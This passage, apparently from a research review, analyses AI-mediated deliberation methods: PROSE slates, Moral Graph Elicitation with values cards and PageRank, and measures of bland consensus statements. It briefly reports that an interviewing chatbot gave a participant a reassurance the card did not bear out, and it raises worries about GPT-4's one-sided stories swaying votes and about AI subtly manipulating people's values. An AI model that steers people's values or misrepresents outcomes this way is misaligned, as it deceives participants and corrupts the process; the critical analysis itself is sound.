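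In the last column, GPT-4o was given the topic but none of the comments. For the obesity drug, it still scored higher than when it was given all of them, and its difference from PROSE in that test was just small enough that it could be due to chance. A slate can therefore sound representative without using any input from the people it is supposed to represent.

A score of 3 means that a statement captures most of a person's points, with some omissions or contradictions, and a score of 4 means that it captures about two thirds. PROSE's averages fall between these levels, which is respectable when each person controls only two to four words. However, in every test, at least one draft gave a group a justified complaint, so none of PROSE's slates fully met the condition under the judge's scores and PROSE's own matching. The drafts used for this check also came from PROSE, which had already rejected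 many of them. Statements that PROSE never generated might have exposed more complaints. The single prompts, on the other hand, had the advantage of a matching based on the judge's own scores, which would typically have raised PROSE's average by about 15%.

The researchers checked the judge against real votes from the Bowling Green consultation. They selected 51 people who had each voted for many of other people's comments and against many others. For 84% of them, the judge gave higher average scores to the comments they supported than to those they opposed. PROSE's predictions did equally well. These results are clearly better than chance, but the test is fairly easy because it averages scores over five comments of each kind and doesn't require a precise rating for any single comment. The judge and PROSE also both relied on GPT-4o, so any bias in how it reads people's comments could have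 affected both.

#### Short, repetitive slates

The slates are rather choppy. PROSE's slate for Bowling Green contains 19 statements that average fewer than nine words each. Six are about traffic and three are about internet access. One of the slates about birth control ends with the one-word statement "Disappointing".

This happens because of how the process adds statements. A longer text that many people would quite like often narrowly misses the required rating. The process then finds a short text that a few of those people like very much, adds it, and removes those few from the pool. By the time it lowers the required rating, too few supporters of the longer text remain. This repeats, and the slate fills up with short variations on one opinion.

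The researchers also tested a version of PROSE that wrote five statements of any length, which is closer to the design of the abortion study. Its slates were two to three times as long but scored lower in all four tests. Some people had opinions that none of the five statements expressed, whereas the original version could include a few words for a small group's opinion.

PROSE took 31 to 65 minutes to produce a slate and processed 9.6 million to 25.4 million input tokens, or more than 100,000 per participant. That may be acceptable for a public consultation that runs for weeks, but it is far too slow for a live discussion.

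### Later tests

More recent studies have mostly tested parts of the method, often on comments people had already written. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) applied justified representation (JR) to the ranking of comments about campus protests from Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on some of each other's. Requiring the top comments to satisfy JR made them considerably more representative without making them worse on other measures of conversational quality.

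Hafid and colleagues compared several ways of selecting opinions from Remesh discussions. No method was best on every criterion, but methods based on social choice theory clearly improved representation. Their own method, which adds diversity to BJR, offered the best balance for slates of up to about five opinions. It uses an approximation because checking BJR exactly takes too long in a large consultation. The results also depend partly on predictions, since each participant votes on only a few opinions and a model predicts their other votes.

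The same theory can also be used to audit choices that people make. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) applies it to deliberative events where participants propose more questions for a panel of experts than there is time to ask. The framework measures how well the chosen questions represent everyone's interests. An organiser could use a check like this without having a language model write anything.

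Kraiczy and colleagues' method selects a few simulated people to answer a chatbot user's question. It did better than random selection and ordinary clustering on political questions and personal advice. But the researchers had no ratings from the humans behind the simulations, so they measured how well the selected answers represented the other simulated people.

That gap could matter a good deal. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares AI agents with participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to build two nuclear reactors. The agents, built from real respondents' survey records, failed to reproduce even the first round of opinions and gave too little weight to other participants' arguments. This doesn't overturn the accuracy figures from the abortion survey, because predicting how a whole public will answer and respond to debate is a different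 task from predicting one person's rating after reading several pages of their views. But it does show that detailed records of real people aren't enough to make a simulation reliable.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might find compatible groups without the clustering program. It might also write a better slate from a single prompt, so better language models won't necessarily widen the proportional method's lead. Testing this would require another survey like the one in August 2024, with new participants rating the slates, preferably on a question less familiar than abortion.

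## Can people who disagree still agree on which values are wiser?

A slate gives each faction its own statement but doesn't resolve their disagreement. Klingefjord and colleagues tried to find agreement through a process called Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE). A chatbot interviews each participant about what matters to them. Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. The researchers claim that people who disagree about abortion can often agree on these judgments.

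Their organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, developed the process with a grant from OpenAI. It set out the plan in August 2023 in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* and described the first trial that October in *OpenAI x DFT*.

### Values as habits of attention

Charles Taylor defines values as criteria of choice that aren't merely instrumental. To work out how to write a value down, Klingefjord and colleagues draw on research into how people search through options. Someone making a choice pays attention to certain things and drops the options that lack them. Klingefjord's team calls each of these criteria an attentional policy, and calls it "constitutive" if the person sees paying attention to it as part of living well. Their final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

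A values card lists such a set under a title and a short summary. The researchers wrote three cards for honesty to show why this is more precise than a single word. "Epistemic Humility" is about noticing doubts and the limits of one's evidence, "Honest Exchange" is about how the other person might misunderstand, and "Embodied Authenticity" is about whether the speaker's words feel true as they say them. Three people who each held a different one of these values could all tick "honesty" in a survey and want a chatbot to behave quite differently.

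The cards can still be vague. One card from the trial, "Igniting Curiosity", includes an instruction for ChatGPT to look for moments when the user's eyes light up, which a text-only chatbot can't see.

The other part of the theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. As Klingefjord and colleagues read her, a third, more comprehensive value can sometimes reconcile two conflicting ones by explaining when each should come first. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of respect for the listener, which might reconcile honesty and tact. Taylor contributes the idea of an "epistemic gain", in which people correct an error or omission in a value they already hold.

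These ideas lead to the definition of "wiser". A person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, after learning to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This may be because A clarifies what was really important about B or balances B with other things that matter.

In the trial's parenting scenario, participants judged that encouraging a child's curiosity was wiser than instilling discipline when motivation was the problem. Both values are meant to lead to a sense of achievement, so a parent could come to see curiosity as a better way to get what they already wanted. Participants didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment. A parent who switched between those two would be deciding that something different mattered, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a shift in focus.

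The definition therefore leaves many pairs of values unranked. It also doesn't require anyone to settle what morality rests on, because each comparison needs only a reason why one value improves on another in a particular situation.

### The case against counting votes for values

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons against averaging people's values, choosing the most popular ones, or using bridging. The first is that values depend on context. Some people disagree because one is single and another has a family of 12, or because one lives in a city and another in a small town. Averaging loses the information about where each value is useful.

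People's values improve as they meet new situations and notice things they had missed. A count of current opinions gives someone who has learned from hard experience the same weight as someone who has never faced the situation. Bridging, which looks for views that opposing groups share, doesn't help, because a value that only a few people have had reason to discover won't yet have broad support.

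The researchers also reject markets and bargaining, which they think can't coordinate enough people at once. Their approach is closer to Wikipedia, where a large group works on a shared object and eventually approves of it.

The argument from context is weaker than it looks, since an organiser could hold a separate vote for each context. The argument from moral learning is stronger. But MGE also counts votes, because a majority decides each comparison and a formula combines the results. Its main difference from a vote for one's favourite value is that participants can say somebody else's value is wiser than their own.

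### From a slogan to a values card

Participants in the trial chose one of three messages that a user might send to ChatGPT:

- A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- A parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave, because he spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework.
- Someone asks what weapons the rioters used on January 6th, the day of the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

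GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If a participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing it was meant to protect. It could also ask for a story from the participant's own life, or for one about someone they admired and what that person would pay attention to. The chatbot then drafted a card, which the participant could correct. Klingefjord and colleagues report that the interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

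The program also searched for cards that meant the same thing. If it found a match, it showed the participant the existing card and prompted them to say how well it represented them. The final set of 85 different values covered roughly 500 people. When the researchers later checked these matches with participants, 95% felt the shared card represented them well.

The researchers reproduce one interview in full. They used a language model to rate how ideological each participant's first answer was, and this participant's scored highest among those about abortion. She wrote that abortion was murder and that the girl shouldn't do it. When the chatbot asked about her own experience, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She said she had been scared and hadn't fully considered the consequences, and that her faith had since matured. After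 a few more questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs.

She accepted the card only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. She still refused after the chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users. When it asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT, she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

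The card reproduced with the interview contains no such restriction. The chatbot's reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the Meaning Alignment Institute's announced aim of one model that people around the world could consider wise.

Her belief that the foetus has a soul, and that abortion therefore kills someone, doesn't appear on the card either. Klingefjord and colleagues see the interview as a way to get past ideology to the value that motivates it. That may be fair when people repeat a slogan they haven't thought about. But this belief was her reason for opposing abortion, and someone who shares it will consider it highly relevant to what the girl should hear.

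The institute's earlier reports describe this filtering fairly explicitly. In a footnote to *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute acknowledges that there isn't always a value beneath a rule, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. For "bad values" such as white supremacy, *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* proposes that the interviewer look for a more relatable motive, such as protecting one's community, until the person agrees that it captures what they meant. So the cards may conflict less than the people do partly because the interview has removed what the people were fighting about.

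### Stories about becoming wiser

Next, GPT-4 compares the cards to find values that could be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each pair, it identifies what both values are really about, what the second clarifies about the first, and how each attentional policy changes. It then writes this reasoning as a short story told by a fictional person.

The narrator of the story about discipline and curiosity used to rely on routines and role models but often felt exhausted. Then the narrator became excited while talking to a friend about astronomy, and went on to research it for hours without needing discipline. The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable way to achieve things.

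Participants see the story with both cards and say whether the person in it became wiser. Each participant judges three stories, and the program chooses ones whose topics are close to the participant's own value.

Klingefjord and colleagues use stories to learn whether the second value clarifies or balances the first, not just which one people prefer. They compare the process to deliberation because participants read some moral reasoning before they vote. They acknowledge that voters may still mean something else by "wiser".

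If a majority thinks the person became wiser, the moral graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second. A language model also writes the context in which each arrow applies, such as "when the user is in distress". The Meaning Alignment Institute says it drops an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers have high entropy, meaning they are spread widely over the four possible judgements (wiser, less wise, unrelated and unsure).

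About 500 people judging three stories each would produce some 1,500 votes. The final graph had 100 arrows, so each rests on an average of at most about 15 votes. That is enough to spot overwhelming agreement, but a view held by one person in ten would typically account for only one or two votes.

### How the graph ranks values

Klingefjord and colleagues find the wisest values for a context using PageRank, the method Google's founders invented to rank web pages by the links between them. Suppose there are four values, and participants have judged A wiser than both B and C, and D wiser than A, which gives the arrows B→A, C→A and A→D. If only direct votes counted, A would win with two to D's one.

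PageRank instead scores each value by the share of time that somebody wandering around the graph would spend at it. At each step, they have an 85% chance of following an arrow out of the value they are at, choosing at random if there are several. Otherwise they jump to any of the four values at random. D has no outgoing arrow, so from there they always jump. The 85% is the usual setting, called the damping factor.

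The wanderer reaches B and C only by jumping, so they have the same score. Calling it b, the others follow:

- A = b + 0.85 × (b + b) = 2.7b
- D = b + 0.85 × 2.7b = 3.295b

The four scores add up to 1, so b is 1/7.995, or about 0.13. A's score is about 0.34, and D has the highest, at about 0.41. Votes that A is wiser than B and C also raised D's score, even if the people who cast them never considered D.

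The institute defends this with an example in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same about Carla's. Since Alice has recognised that Betty is wise about this subject, Alice's vote can also count for Carla's value. The 2024 paper compares this to filling a job by following a chain of referrals to the best person, instead of asking the whole world to vote for a candidate.

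The damping factor determines how much the votes passed along the arrows count. In the four-value example, A has two direct votes, and D beats it only if the factor is above 0.5. The institute proposed an adjustable setting for how far to follow the arrows because it thought there might be a trade-off between finding wiser values and keeping the result democratically legitimate.

#### Does wisdom carry over from one step to the next?

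Passing votes along assumes that the comparisons are transitive. If A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, then D should also be wiser than B in the same context. This is plausible for one person who applies the definition consistently. If A replaced B for them and they no longer need A, they presumably don't need B either.

Chaining arrows together is less safe when they come from different people. In Condorcet's example, three voters each rank the options consistently, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The example of Alice and Betty also assumes that endorsing someone's value means trusting their judgement about other values. In the trial, Betty might not have voted on the second arrow, because people could judge a story that began with a value they had never held.

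Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest, based on a survey question, that it holds for at least one step. Participants saw their own value placed between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and most thought its position was fair. This mainly shows that people accept the arrows next to their own value. A direct test would ask a new group to compare B with D without mentioning A, but the researchers don't report one.

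The graph contained only one small cycle, which is mildly encouraging. But 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and the 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them, so a cycle had few chances to appear. GPT-4 had also selected the pairs because one value could plausibly improve on the other.

A group's ranking of values may be consistent without reflecting any member's judgement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether language models' moral choices fit any ranking of values. Combining a model's answers produced a transitive pattern that matched none of the individual sets of choices. The result may not apply to people, but it is a reason to check a group's ranking against its members' own.

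PageRank can also produce a strange ranking when the arrows are consistent. Suppose participants judge that a fifth value, E, is also wiser than A. From A, the wanderer now goes to D half the time and to E the other half, so D and E split the support that A passes on. A then ranks first with a score of about 0.30, ahead of D and E at about 0.24 each, even though participants judged both of them wiser than A.

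This happens with standard PageRank, and it violates Arrow's condition that a third option shouldn't change how two others rank. A simple safeguard would be to never choose a value as the wisest if an arrow leads from it to a wiser one.

### What 500 Americans thought of it

The participants matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% said they felt well represented by the process, 75.2% that they had gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3% that they had learned something about other people's values. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Republicans, even more strongly than Democrats, endorsed the values they had submitted and voted for.

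Participants whose first answers were more ideological felt no less well represented by their cards than other participants did. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the interview wasn't an attempt to convert them. The result does suggest that few people resented the process. But the woman who wanted her card to apply only to Christians also said yes in the end, so a yes doesn't always mean the card captured what someone thought.

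The other headline figure, 89%, needs more care because the researchers describe it in several ways. In the main account, participants saw their own card with its two neighbours, and 89% agreed that their card's position was fair. In the abstract, 89% thought the final moral graph was fair. In an appendix, the figure is the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Edelman and colleagues later wrote that 89% had found both the process and the output fair.

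The main account supports only the narrowest version of the claim that people who disagree can still agree on which values are wiser. Participants judged the position of one card after seeing three of the 85 cards. Someone could accept that position because other people had voted for it, without agreeing that the winning value was wiser.

#### The comparison with Polis

Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two deliberations on Polis with 300 people each, again representative of the US. One repeated Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic used Polis to let members of the public propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. In the other, participants discussed how ChatGPT should respond to the girl considering an abortion. MGE scored higher on every survey question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy, including whether people trusted the process and whether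 it expressed what they cared about.

Participants had very different experiences in MGE and Polis. In MGE, they had a long conversation with a chatbot that showed interest in them, thanked them repeatedly and wrote a card for their approval. In Polis, they read short comments and voted on them. The abortion deliberation started with 25 comments taken from the MGE interviews, all of them first responses given before the chatbot had asked what lay behind them.

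People may simply enjoy being interviewed, so the comparison can't show how much the moral graph contributed. Measuring its contribution would require a third group to go through the same interviews and then vote for their favourite cards in the ordinary way. The institute also cautioned in *OpenAI x DFT* that satisfaction would probably fall once a moral graph had real consequences that some people disliked.

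#### Did expertise rise to the top?

If the argument from moral learning is right, people with relevant experience should have more influence without anyone appointing them as experts. The researchers tested this on the abortion scenario. They used a language model to search the interviews for people who said they had considered an abortion or had one. It found 60 such conversations, which produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%).

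As the researchers added more arrows to the graph, Informed Autonomy rose to the top of the PageRank results. When they counted only direct votes, it fell slightly. The theory predicts this pattern, but the result covers only one value in one scenario, and the abstract's claim that the process "often" brings expert values to the top is much broader.

Informed Autonomy also may not represent the experts' view. In 78% of the 60 conversations, the value was not Informed Autonomy. The woman who believed abortion was murder said that she would have had one in college, so she probably counts as an expert by the researchers' own test. The winning value in her part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

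GPT-4 could also have helped Informed Autonomy to rise. Companies commonly train chatbots to inform people and let them decide. If this made GPT-4's stories leading to Informed Autonomy more convincing, the value would have gained arrows whether or not experienced people favoured it.

### How much of the agreement comes from the method?

The institute finds it surprising that a clear moral graph emerged at all, because people usually assume that humans disagree about values. The institute marks some values as points of agreement between Republicans and Democrats. A footnote in *OpenAI x DFT* says this was confirmed by searching for cases where a Republican chose one value, a Democrat chose another, and both judged a third value wiser than their own. Such a case needs only one person from each party, so it doesn't show that most Republicans and most Democrats agreed.

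#### The stories all argue for one side

GPT-4 was instructed to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants could disagree, but they read only a case for the change. A reader might approve of the narrator in the astronomy story because they believe curiosity is wiser than discipline, or because the narrator started out exhausted and ended up happy.

The opposite story would be equally sensible. A narrator who always followed their curiosity might start one project after another and abandon each when it got difficult. They might then learn from a patient music teacher that they needed a routine to go deep enough into anything to enjoy it. That would fit the definition of wiser just as well, because discipline would clarify what the narrator had wanted from curiosity.

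To check this, researchers could show half the participants one story and the other half the reversed story. If most people in both groups said the narrator had become wiser, the arrow would mainly reflect the storytelling. If most people in both groups judged curiosity to be wiser, the arrow would be much more convincing. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report a test with reversed stories, or one where people compared the two cards without a story.

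This is the most serious gap in the evidence for convergence. A reader raised a broader version of this concern when the researchers presented their work on the forum LessWrong, in *new paper on aligning ai with human values*. The reader's biggest question was whether the researchers had data on how sensible changes to the process affected the results.

#### The graph leaves conflicts out

According to Klingefjord and colleagues, MGE avoids conflict by replacing slogans with the values behind them, assigning values to different contexts, and searching for a third value that balances two others. If none of this works, it doesn't recommend either value over the other, which they say happened about 4% of the time. Similarly, in the 2023 report, 2 of 71 potential arrows were dropped because voters disagreed about the direction.

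The four per cent figure, which sounds very low for topics like abortion, counts only the conflicts that remained after all the earlier steps. It excludes beliefs that the interview left off the cards and pairs of values that GPT-4 never turned into a story. Leaving a gap is more honest than forcing an answer, but the gaps may be where people most need a decision, and the researchers would leave those cases to the model's discretion.

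The institute expects real power struggles to show up as cycles, because each group would claim that its own value was wiser than the other's. It recommends removing the arrows in such cycles and using another procedure, such as voting. But the rules for keeping arrows make these cycles less likely. If two large groups disagree about the same pair of values, the rules drop the arrow between those values, so it can't form a cycle. If a large majority votes in its own interest against a small minority, the arrows all point toward the majority's values. The graph then looks coherent, even though the institute lists protecting minorities from majorities as an aim in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*.

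Cards that suit many situations would also produce agreement. In another part of the trial, participants saw a mixture of cards and selected the values that would be wise for their chosen scenario. They selected cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations.

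That may be right, but it fits poorly with their argument that values are highly contextual. If a card written for a question about weapons works equally well for a question about abortion, it may contain little that is specific to either. The program also preselected cards similar to each participant's own value, so participants may never have seen cards that were clearly out of place.

#### Advice is an easier question than law

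The abortion scenario concerns a girl who is already deciding what to do. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider when replying to her, and many could agree that it should help her think clearly or find someone more experienced to talk to. They didn't have to decide whether she should be allowed to have an abortion. The Meaning Alignment Institute acknowledges this and reports that Republicans and Democrats agreed on the values for a response despite their different views on abortion.

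This kind of agreement is useful for deciding how a chatbot should talk to people, and a survey about abortion law would have found less of it. But the question isn't entirely neutral. Advice that helps a woman make her own choice presupposes that the choice is hers, which is part of what opponents of legal abortion dispute.

The institute also says that MGE isn't suitable for deciding which side should win. It designed the process for questions with an answer that balances everyone's concerns. Many political conflicts, including the one over abortion law, may have no such answer, so the trial can't show that MGE would find agreement in those conflicts.

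### How the researchers respond, and what came next

The institute anticipated some of these objections before the trial. In August 2023, it warned that the chatbot might be "leading the witness" by giving people cards that didn't represent their true position, or by planting false values that served whoever ran the system. It also worried that the interviews might work better for fluent English speakers, or for people used to examining their own motives. Klingefjord and colleagues haven't yet shown whether MGE works in very different cultures, and they mention Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates as examples.

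Their main evidence against the charge of leading participants is that participants approved their own cards, and most said afterwards that the values expressed what they cared about. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about the interviews, though the Christian participant's case shows its limits. It doesn't address the worry about the stories, because people can be happy with their own card and still be swayed by a story when they compare two others.

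Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the model's stories could bias the process, and say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones, taken from conversations in which users describe how their values changed. That would be an improvement because the stories would describe changes that really happened, but the organisers would still have to include people whose values had changed in the opposite direction.

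The Meaning Alignment Institute hoped that a superintelligent AI could one day extend the moral graph while humans checked its reasoning. It had already said that this would work only if the AI could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary changes of value. This stricter condition also applies to GPT-4's stories, and a test with reversed stories would show whether GPT-4 meets it.

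In 2024, the researchers were training a model on a new, larger moral graph and expected to know soon whether users preferred the model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a now-completed $5,550 grant to generate synthetic data for training an open model. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications* lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" among its funded projects in progress. Synthetic data may help with training, but it can't show whether a larger, more varied group of people would agree.

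The Meaning Alignment Institute has since made the method part of a broader programme to align both institutions and AI systems with what people value. Its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes hypothetical AI representatives that would negotiate quickly using a structured understanding of their constituents' values. Edelman set out the theory with colleagues including Michiel Bakker and Michael Henry Tessler, who worked on the Habermas Machine.

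They argue that free text, such as the Collective Constitutional AI principle "The AI should be fun", is too loose to guide a model reliably. They also consider generative social choice only a partial solution, because a system that extrapolates from people's earlier preferences lacks accountability and assumes that those preferences stay the same.

Edelman and colleagues present MGE as a case study but report no new trial. They describe their general approach as "still mostly theoretical". Their open questions include whether MGE can work with larger and more diverse populations, and how to tell whether an AI system that helps someone think through a decision about values is giving real moral assistance or subtly manipulating them.

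## When does a statement that everyone accepts say too little?

The methods described so far all rely on people approving a text, whether a group statement, one item on a slate or a values card. People may approve a text because it addresses their disagreement or because it avoids the subject. A bland statement is one that a group accepts because it leaves open the questions that divide the group.

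It makes sense to call a statement bland only when a group disagrees and the statement avoids the disagreement. Five people who all want a higher minimum wage can say so together without hiding anything, so unanimous approval doesn't prove that a statement is bland. A short statement can also take a clear side, as "Abolish the minimum wage" does.

### Four checks

Blandness can sound like a matter of taste, but four questions make it testable:

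- Does the statement exclude any position that a member of the group holds?
- Would it settle a concrete decision?
- Do people on opposite sides read it the same way?
- Does support survive when somebody fills in the details?

*Agora* (2026) describes a system for teaching people to find consensus with the help of AI personas. Its scoring rubric gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a text that may have high support but low quality. Suppose five people are discussing the minimum wage while inflation is at 3%. Two want a large rise, one wants a rise that matches inflation, one wants a freeze, and one wants to abolish the minimum wage. The table compares the vague statement with a specific one.

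| Check | "The wage should be fair" | "The minimum wage should rise by 8% next April, with an extra year for firms with fewer than ten staff" |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes a position in the group | No. Even the person who wants abolition can believe that freely agreed pay is fair. | Yes. It rules out abolition, a freeze and a rise of only 3%. |
| Settles a decision | No. A café with 20 staff can't tell whether it has to pay more in April. | Yes. The café has to raise its lowest wages to the new minimum. |
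| Opponents read it the same way | No. They disagree about whether a freeze would be fair. | Yes. They all know that a freeze would contradict it. |
| Support survives the details | Probably not. Adding "so it should rise by 8%" would lose at least two people. | Mostly. The new hourly rate follows from the text. |

The specific statement passes every check but would start with less support. A proposal that one person loves and four hate could also pass, because the checks measure how much a text commits people to, not whether it is fair or wise. High approval combined with failed checks is the evidence that a statement is bland.

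The check on excluded positions can miss a real, if limited, agreement. If all five people in the group agreed that the minimum wage shouldn't fall, a statement of that view would exclude none of them, but it would still settle whether to cut the wage.

#### Measuring whether people read a text the same way

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* turns the check on opponents' readings into a number called DELTA. The researchers take a text and a set of concrete cases, and ask a varied group of raters whether the text permits each case and whether it prohibits it. A rater counts as 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits", and one half if they think the text does neither. If x is the average across raters, then

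disagreement about the case = 4 × x × (1 − x)

The DELTA score is the average disagreement across all the cases. In the wage example, suppose two of the five people think a freeze is compatible with a fair wage and three think it isn't. Then x is 0.4 and the disagreement is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. Everyone agrees that the 8% rise rules out a freeze, so the disagreement there is 0. If a text doesn't cover a case and all the raters recognise this, x is 0.5 and the disagreement is 1. DELTA therefore counts both omissions and conflicting readings as disagreement.

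This measure can still miss one form of blandness. "The government should be free to set the minimum wage at any level, including zero" clearly permits a freeze, a large rise and abolition. Raters would agree that it permits all three, so it would score 0, even though it rules out none of the group's positions. A low score is a good sign only if the text also rules something out.

Polling people about dozens of cases is expensive, so the researchers mostly used language models to invent the cases and simulate the raters. They compared the results with human judgements of 20 policies on campus speech, using 20 real controversies as cases. Thirty Americans, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged each policy. The simulated scores had a moderate correlation of 0.48 with the human ones.

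Asking a language model directly to rate how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse. When the researchers built a set of policies whose wording sounded clearer or vaguer than it really was, the direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of their true order. This is a problem for rubrics like *Agora*'s, which asks a model to score a statement's clarity and specificity from 0 to 100. The rubric rightly keeps quality separate from popularity, but a model could easily give a statement a high score for its decisive tone.

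#### Filling in the details

The last check matters because someone eventually has to apply the text. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the term "coalition fracture" for what can happen when a language model fixes the meaning of a word whose vagueness kept a group together. It also describes a less visible failure, in which a model interprets the same phrase differently for different users, who still believe they agree. Either could happen if residents endorsed a "fair" wage and then asked a chatbot what "fair" meant.

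Some evidence suggests that unclear wording leads to disputes later. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* cites a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal of prediction markets, where people bet on future events under written contracts. A language model scored the contracts' clarity against a hand-built rubric. Given one contract that later ended in dispute and one that didn't, the scores identified the disputed one about 75% of the time.

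The Habermas Machine trials came close to running this check. Participants chose between a statement and a version revised after their critiques, but the revision didn't have to be more detailed. To test this properly, researchers would write out what the statement implies for a few real decisions, then ask the same people whether they still endorse it.

### Why protecting the least satisfied member can reward vagueness

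The Rawlsian rule chooses the text with the highest lowest rating. A specific text usually disappoints somebody, while a vague one may disappoint nobody very much. Suppose the five people rate three statements from 1 to 7, where the compromise links the minimum wage to inflation and cuts taxes for small employers:

| | Large rise | Large rise | Match inflation | Freeze | Abolish | Average | Lowest |
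|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair wage | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8% rise | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.4 | 1 |
| Compromise | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.2 | 5 |

If the first two statements are the only options, the Rawlsian rule selects the fair wage and averaging selects the 8% rise. If the compromise is also an option, both rules select it. So the Rawlsian rule selects a vague statement only when the pool has no specific statement that everybody rates higher. Such a statement may not exist, or the language model may have failed to write it. Chooi and colleagues raise the second possibility when they ask whether 16 drafts from the same model, and four finalists chosen this way, are enough to find common ground.

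The wording of the rating question also matters. All five might answer 6 when asked how much they agree that the wage should be fair, so the vague statement would score higher than the compromise, but they might answer 2 when asked how well it captures their view. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials rated their agreement, while Fish and colleagues asked people how well a statement captured their viewpoint, which gives vague texts less of an advantage. PROSE's second score, which measures how many of a person's specific points a text includes, serves the same purpose.

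The pressure to leave out details grows with the size of the group. Suppose one person in ten finds a detail unacceptable, and people's objections are independent. The chance that a random group contains no objector is 59% for a group of five, but only about 0.5% for a group of 50. A mediator that has to satisfy everyone in the larger group would nearly always drop the detail. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues say the Habermas Machine's statements were informative in small groups, but warn that scaling it up to larger, more diverse groups and optimising for endorsement might lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

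#### Majority rule and the minority's veto

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze voting method instead of the Rawlsian rule, and this method can choose a specific statement over a vague one that the minority prefers. Suppose three members want statement P, two want its opposite Q, and everyone ranks a vague statement V second. The Schulze method picks P, which the two-person minority likes least, because P beats both of the others by 3 to 2.

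Chooi and colleagues would use the proportional veto core to guarantee minorities influence in every possible deliberation. In this example, the two supporters of Q are 40% of the group, so they can block any statement if they prefer more than 60% of the options to it. They can block P because they prefer two of the three options, Q and V, to it. The three supporters of P can block Q in the same way, which leaves only V.

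Adding a specific compromise C that everyone ranks second, ahead of V in third, changes this. The whole group now prefers C to V, so V is blocked and C is the only statement that isn't. Protecting the minority therefore doesn't have to produce a bland result, but it makes the group more dependent on a generator that can write C.

### Adding up ratings across a slate

A slate can avoid this pressure because nobody has to accept all of it. Whether it does depends on how the process counts each person's ratings. Fish and colleagues show this with two people who need two statements:

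| | Specific statement A | Specific statement B | General statement G | General statement H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Some fairness conditions from the theory of committee elections assume that a person's satisfaction is the sum of their ratings for everything on the slate. The specific pair gives each person 3 + 0 = 3, and the general pair gives each person 2 + 2 = 4. By this measure both people are better off with the general pair, G and H, so these conditions rule out the specific pair.

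BJR requires the specific pair, A and B, because every other slate leaves someone with a justified complaint. With two people and a slate of two statements, a fair share is one person, so each person can make a complaint alone. If the slate is G and H, person 1 gets a statement they rate 2 but rates A at 3, which gives them a justified complaint at the level of 3. Person 2 has the same complaint about B. A slate of A and G fails because person 2 still has that complaint.

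The bias towards general statements grows with the size of the slate. Suppose five people each rate their own specific statement 6 and the other four specific statements 0. A slate of five general statements then gets a higher total rating if everyone rates each of them above 1.2. On the scale that Fish and colleagues used in their abortion survey, 2 means that a statement captures a person's view "moderately". Five general statements rated 2 add up to 10 per person, compared with 6 for the slate in which everyone has a statement that fits them exceptionally well.

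Adding up ratings can be reasonable when each statement covers a different aspect of the topic, because a person may then want several statements that they partly agree with. Fish and colleagues accept that other choices would have been reasonable, but they object that adding up ratings to summarise opinion would produce "slates of vague, inoffensive statements", which tell readers little about how opinions are distributed.

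### Do mediators actually produce bland texts?

Without a safeguard, language models will write bland statements. In early tests for the abortion study, some drafts took no position. One described abortion as "a sensitive and controversial topic that evokes strong emotions and differing opinions". Everyone in the country could accept this, and it excludes no view of what the law should be. Fish and colleagues added a filter to catch such drafts, but it didn't flag any in the final study.

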